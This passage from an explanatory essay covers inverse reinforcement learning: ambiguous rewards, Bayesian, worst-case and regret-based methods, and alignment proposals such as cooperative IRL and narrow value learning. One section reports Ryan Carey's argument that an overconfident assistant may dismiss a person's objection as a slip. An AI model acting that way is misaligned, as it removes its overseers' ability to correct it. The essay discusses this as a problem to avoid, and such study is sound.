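Some of the fitted numbers clearly compensate for errors in the map rather than measure preferences. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the program gave it a large positive adjustment. In Spokane, the program gave a large negative adjustment to a stretch that the map wrongly listed as drivable. These adjustments improve the routes, but if someone corrected the Nottingham entry and left the adjustment in place, the reward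 would favour that road more than drivers do.

The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so many people were presumably following a route Google Maps had suggested. If so, a match between the suggestion and the trip partly reflects the earlier system's choices.

Three different models of how people turn wants into actions predicted car trips almost equally well. With the best kind of reward, maximum-entropy IRL matched 50.1 percent of trips, and Boltzmann rationality matched 49.9 percent. The team's own method, which assumes that people weigh up all the possible routes for the next few segments and then take the best route from there, matched 50.3 percent. Yet the three models would assign different rewards to the same trips. The team acknowledge that their method will learn some rewards that don't reflect travellers' true preferences.

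### Keeping a distribution over rewards

When the setting changes, rewards that fit the observed behaviour equally well can lead to different actions. Most IRL programs return one of these rewards and plan with it as if it were correct. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* classes these as "best-case" methods, since they are guaranteed to work only if the returned reward is the right one. The alternative is to keep all the candidate rewards and look for a policy that does reasonably well under them.

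Bayesian IRL keeps them as a probability distribution. The analyst starts with a *prior*, which says how plausible each reward is before seeing any behaviour, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(reward | demonstrations) ∝ p(demonstrations | reward) × p(reward)

The result, the *posterior*, covers both kinds of uncertainty. More demonstrations narrow it in the directions that behaviour reveals but leave it about as wide as the prior in the others.

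The junction example shows how much then depends on the prior. Here x is the extra reward for turning right instead of left, y is the extra reward for being at G instead of D, and unlimited walks establish only that x + y = 1. If an analyst's prior for each number is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior centres on x = y = 0.5. After the streets swap, turning left is worth y − x more than turning right, so this posterior gives a 50 percent probability that left is better. Another analyst sees the same walks but doubts that people care much about turns as such, and so gives x a standard deviation of 0.5. This posterior centres on x = 0.2 and y = 0.8, and gives a 75 percent probability that left is better.

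Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. Their program drew samples from the posterior and had to solve the planning problem again for each one, which limited it to small worlds. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of this work by learning a distribution over Q, the value of taking an action and then behaving optimally. Getting from Q back to the reward takes one step:

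r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Theirs is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels, in two Atari games. However, the program trains its posterior only where it has data. Uncertainty matters most in places the demonstrator never went, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding records of other behaviour there, such as the learner's own.

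### Averaging the candidates

A policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so its average score over many rewards equals its score on the average reward. In symbols, if J(π, r) is what policy π earns under reward r, and r̄ is the average of the candidates, then

E[J(π, r)] = J(π, r̄)

So the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for r̄. The second analyst at the junction would plan with x = 0.2 and y = 0.8, and turn left after the swap.

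Averaging therefore takes little computation, but the analyst still has to decide how to weight the candidates. *Closed-Form Reward Centroids* shows that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others before anyone has observed any behaviour. Suppose Anna can take street A at once, or walk on to a corner and choose between B and C, and only these three streets carry rewards. Each street is equally likely to be the best, so the policy of walking on and taking B is optimal with probability 1/3, and so is the policy of walking on and taking C. Two policies start with A and differ only in what she would do at the corner. They split the remaining 1/3, so each is optimal with probability 1/6.

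To fix this, the paper chooses a set of rewards in which every policy gets equal weight. It then derives a formula for the average, or *centroid*, of the rewards in that set that fit the demonstrations. Weighting policies equally is neutral about behaviour, which seems a reasonable default for an analyst who knows nothing else. Oddly, though, it makes the prior depend on the map, so the same analyst would start with different beliefs about what Anna wants if she lived in a town with different streets.

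### Preparing for the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, do not use a prior. They define each use of a reward by a set of possible choices and a loss for each choice under each reward. The analyst then makes the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit. They call this worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for that use.

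For the junction, assume that neither x nor y is negative, so x can be anything from 0 to 1 and y = 1 − x. The table shows the result of using the same unlimited data in four ways.

| Use | Safest choice | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the original junction | Turn right | 0 |
| Plan for the swapped junction | Turn each way half the time | 0.5 |
| Estimate how much better left is after the swap | 0 | 1 |
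| Estimate x and y themselves | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.71 |

The losses are in different units (the last is a distance between pairs of numbers), so the rows can't be ranked. But they show that the walks can be perfect for one purpose and nearly useless for another. They also give the analyst a figure to check before using the reward, and a program that returns one reward doesn't provide that figure.

The worst case can also be misleading. If x could lie anywhere from −1 to 2, the largest loss at the swapped junction would be 1.5 instead of 0.5, even though the walks would be the same. *Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, a later paper by the same authors, criticises the approach for this reason and adds that it can be too cautious and that the safest policy is generally hard to compute.

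### Low regret under every reward that fits well enough

With few demonstrations, the true reward may not be among those that fit *best*. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore also keep rewards under which the demonstrator did well but not perfectly. Their method is called PAGAR, for Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward. In its simplest version, the fit of a reward r is

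fit(r) = (demonstrator's total under r) − (best possible total under r)

A reward's fit is never above zero. PAGAR keeps every reward whose fit is at least δ, a threshold the analyst sets. The *regret* of a policy under a reward is the best possible total minus the total the policy earns. PAGAR looks for the policy whose largest regret over the kept rewards is smallest.

Using regret also prevents the trivial reward of zero everywhere from influencing the result, because every policy has zero regret under that reward.

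In practice, each round of training has three steps:

1. Train one policy, the antagonist, to do as well as possible on the current reward.
2. Train a second policy, the protagonist, on the same reward, using the experience of both.
3. Change the reward to widen the antagonist's lead over the protagonist, with a penalty if the fit drops below δ.

The method outputs the protagonist policy. Zhou and Li prove that this policy will be acceptable for the task if two conditions hold. Some of the kept rewards must score every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one by a wide enough margin, and some policy must have low regret under all the kept rewards, including the misleading ones. They expect these conditions to be easiest to meet when a task has a clear success or failure. A person's values rarely define success and failure that clearly.

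To test transfer, Zhou and Li took ten demonstrations from a small grid maze and trained policies in two harder versions of it and in a maze with four rooms. PAGAR did better than GAIL, a bottleneck version of GAIL, and IQ-Learn, a method that learns Q directly. These results are encouraging, but PAGAR kept changing the reward while the policy trained in the new maze, whereas the standard test keeps the reward fixed. The experiment therefore shows that PAGAR can train a good policy in a new maze, but it doesn't show whether any of the rewards PAGAR learned could do so alone.

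PAGAR's gains in unchanged settings were uneven. When Zhou and Li added it to RECOIL, which learns only from recorded data, the average score over four runs rose from 80.8 to 92.9 on the simulated half-cheetah and stayed at 108.4 on the walker.

The threshold matters a great deal. Suppose Anna's employer has moved and three routes lead to the new office. The table gives the regret of each route under three candidate rewards.

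| What the reward counts | Fit | Ring road | Canal path | Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Trees | −0.1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Distance from water | −0.5 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

If δ is 0, only minutes count, and the best route is the ring road. If δ is −0.1, the canal path is best, with a largest regret of 2. If δ is −0.5, the park is best, with a largest regret of 6, because a poorly fitting reward rules out the canal. The demonstrations don't determine which threshold is right.

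Zhou and Li suggest starting with a strict threshold and adjusting it according to how well the resulting policy performs. This is easy in a maze with a score. For Anna, the nearest equivalent is to choose δ by how well the resulting routes match her own in a held-out setting, such as the fortnight when the footbridge was closed.

### Predictions that hold under every reward

Choosing between the candidates is sometimes unnecessary. The economists Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues showed in 2021 that some predictions about new conditions are the same under every reward that fits. In the simplest case, the council pays people to take certain streets and changes nothing else, which raises every candidate by the same known amounts. All the rewards for states and actions that fit a soft-optimal policy differ only by shaping. That remains true after the payments are added,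 because the dynamics are unchanged, so the candidates still predict the same behaviour.

At the original junction, a payment worth 0.5 for turning left lowers the log-odds of a right turn from 1 to 0.5. The walker then turns right 62 percent of the time, whether she likes G, turning right, or a bit of both. The analyst does need to know how much reward the payment is worth to the walker. Swapping the streets is different because it changes the dynamics.

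An analyst who can't fully predict behaviour in a new setting may still be able to rule some of it out. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies a related problem in which the analyst knows what an AI system is trying to achieve but not how it believes the world works. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows how well each works for its usual patients. It then meets patients taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Only two-fifths of the usual patients had that level, and they add 0.2 to the second treatment's overall success rate relative to the first. Nobody has seen what either treatment does at that level for the other three-fifths, so they could shift the difference by up to 0.6 either way. The AI might therefore believe that the second treatment's advantage is anything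 from −0.4 to 0.8, and the analyst can't rule out either choice.

If nine-tenths of the usual patients had been at that level, the unseen tenth could have shifted the difference by at most 0.1, and a moderate advantage among the other nine-tenths would have been enough to rule out one of the choices. Bellot and colleagues point out that ruling out a choice this way could be useful for safety when that choice is dangerous.

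### Judging what is good for someone

Economists want to know whether a policy makes people better off, as well as what people will do. Rawat and Rust give this as a main reason to infer preferences instead of just summarising behaviour. The walker's gain from the payment at the junction is the same under every candidate reward, because shaping raises her value before and after the payment by the same amount. The soft value at the junction rises from log(e + 1) = 1.31 to log(e + e^0.5) = 1.47, a gain of 0.16.

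But that answer depends on why she doesn't always make the same turn. If, as economists usually assume, she has reasons the analyst can't see, such as a friend to meet on the left-hand street, the entropy bonus stands for real benefits to her, and 0.16 is right. If she is just careless, the bonus doesn't benefit her, and her gain is only the rise in her average reward from 0.73 to 0.81, which is 0.08. The benefit differs by a factor of two even though the behaviour, the reward and the predictions are the same in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about wants and mistakes means that more observation can't settle which explanation is right.

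There are several positions on what a machine should do about this.

**The machine can stay uncertain and let the person correct it.** Stuart Russell has proposed that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Bajgar and colleagues see Bayesian IRL as a way to put this into practice. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues turned the idea into a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a machine are both scored by the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the person has a reason to teach the machine. For example, Anna might walk the long way through the park once to show her assistant that she likes trees, which could resolve an ambiguity that her ordinary commutes never would.

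Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose the assistant is considering a new route for Anna, with an 80 percent probability of being worth 5 to her and a 20 percent probability of being worth −10. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. If it asks, and she vetoes the route only when it is bad for her, the average is 0.8 × 5 = 4. Even if she gives the wrong answer one time in four, asking is still worth 2.5 on average.

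But if the assistant is already certain that the route is worth 5, asking can only do harm, because she might wrongly say no. Ryan Carey has similarly argued that a machine can lose its incentive to accept correction when its model of the person is wrong. For example, by the time Anna objects to the conclusion that she dislikes the passage behind the church, the program may be confident enough to treat her objection as a slip. This approach therefore needs a posterior that stays wide wherever the data or the human model is weak, because a machine with a single overfitted reward has no reason to ask.

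**One option is to learn only narrow values.** In 2015, Paul Christiano distinguished *narrow* value learning, where a machine learns a person's goals and preferences in particular tasks, from *ambitious* value learning, where it learns what the person would want in the long run, well enough to act on it in almost any situation. A narrow assistant learns which streets Anna likes and when she wants it to check with her, while an ambitious one works out whether she should move to another country. The argument for narrow learning is that it could be very useful while leaving the large decisions to Anna. In a 2018 series of essays, Rohin Shah argued that ambitious learning is very hard, partly because it has to work in situations unlike any that people have demonstrated.

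The usual reply is that a capable machine will meet such situations anyway, and narrow preferences won't cover them. That is fair, but it is also a reason to restrict what the machine does without asking. A more practical difficulty is that narrow learning also needs some transfer. Reaching a target is about as narrow as a goal can be, yet the reward AIRL learned for the robot arm failed on the more distant targets.

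**Another option is to give up the idea that values are a reward.** In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that no reward function could capture what people value, even with perfect data. People form their preferences from values and reasons, and the same preference can come from different reasons. Anna might walk because she enjoys it, or because she thinks driving is wrong. Some values may also have no common scale. If she can't rank a career against time with her children, giving each option a number adds a ranking she doesn't have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on these standards.

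One reply is that a machine choosing a route must rank the options somehow, and a reward is a clear way to do it. A reward can also refer to reasons if the state description includes them. This supports using rewards to make decisions, but it leaves most of the objection about recovering values unanswered, since the person's behaviour may contain no ranking to recover. Standards for a role don't remove the problem of transfer either. Somebody still has to say what a good assistant does in a new case, and examples of good assistance could mislead a learner in the same ways that Anna's walks do.

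*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward but splits it into named parts. People first agree on a list of values for a situation, such as efficiency and sustainability in choosing a route. Experts then compare routes on one value at a time, and the program learns a separate reward for each value from their comparisons. Finally, it infers from a particular person's behaviour how much weight that person gives each value.

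In their example, a short trip through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway trip scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city trip at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway trip at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She therefore takes the motorway, even though it scores worse on efficiency, which matters more to her.

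This approach is attractive because a person can read the result and dispute it. Anna can disagree with "You care about time twice as much as fuel", but not with 360 million numbers for road segments. The expert comparisons also add information that her behaviour lacks, because they fix what each value means before anyone looks at her choices.

However, they don't determine the weights. The driver's choice of the motorway shows only that she gives efficiency less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability, and more choices narrow the range only if they offer different trade-offs. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that in one of their two simulated tests, based on Shanghai's roads, correlations between the values made a driver's weights harder to learn, as happens when the greener route is also the quicker one. The weights also depend on the units. If the experts' scores for efficiency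 were in minutes instead of hours, the same driver's weight on it would be sixty times smaller.

The method also assumes that everyone means the same thing by each value, that people choose rationally according to their values, and that a weighted sum can represent how they combine them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the last assumption. If Anna thinks some things should never be traded for a few minutes, the program will still set a rate at which to trade them for time.
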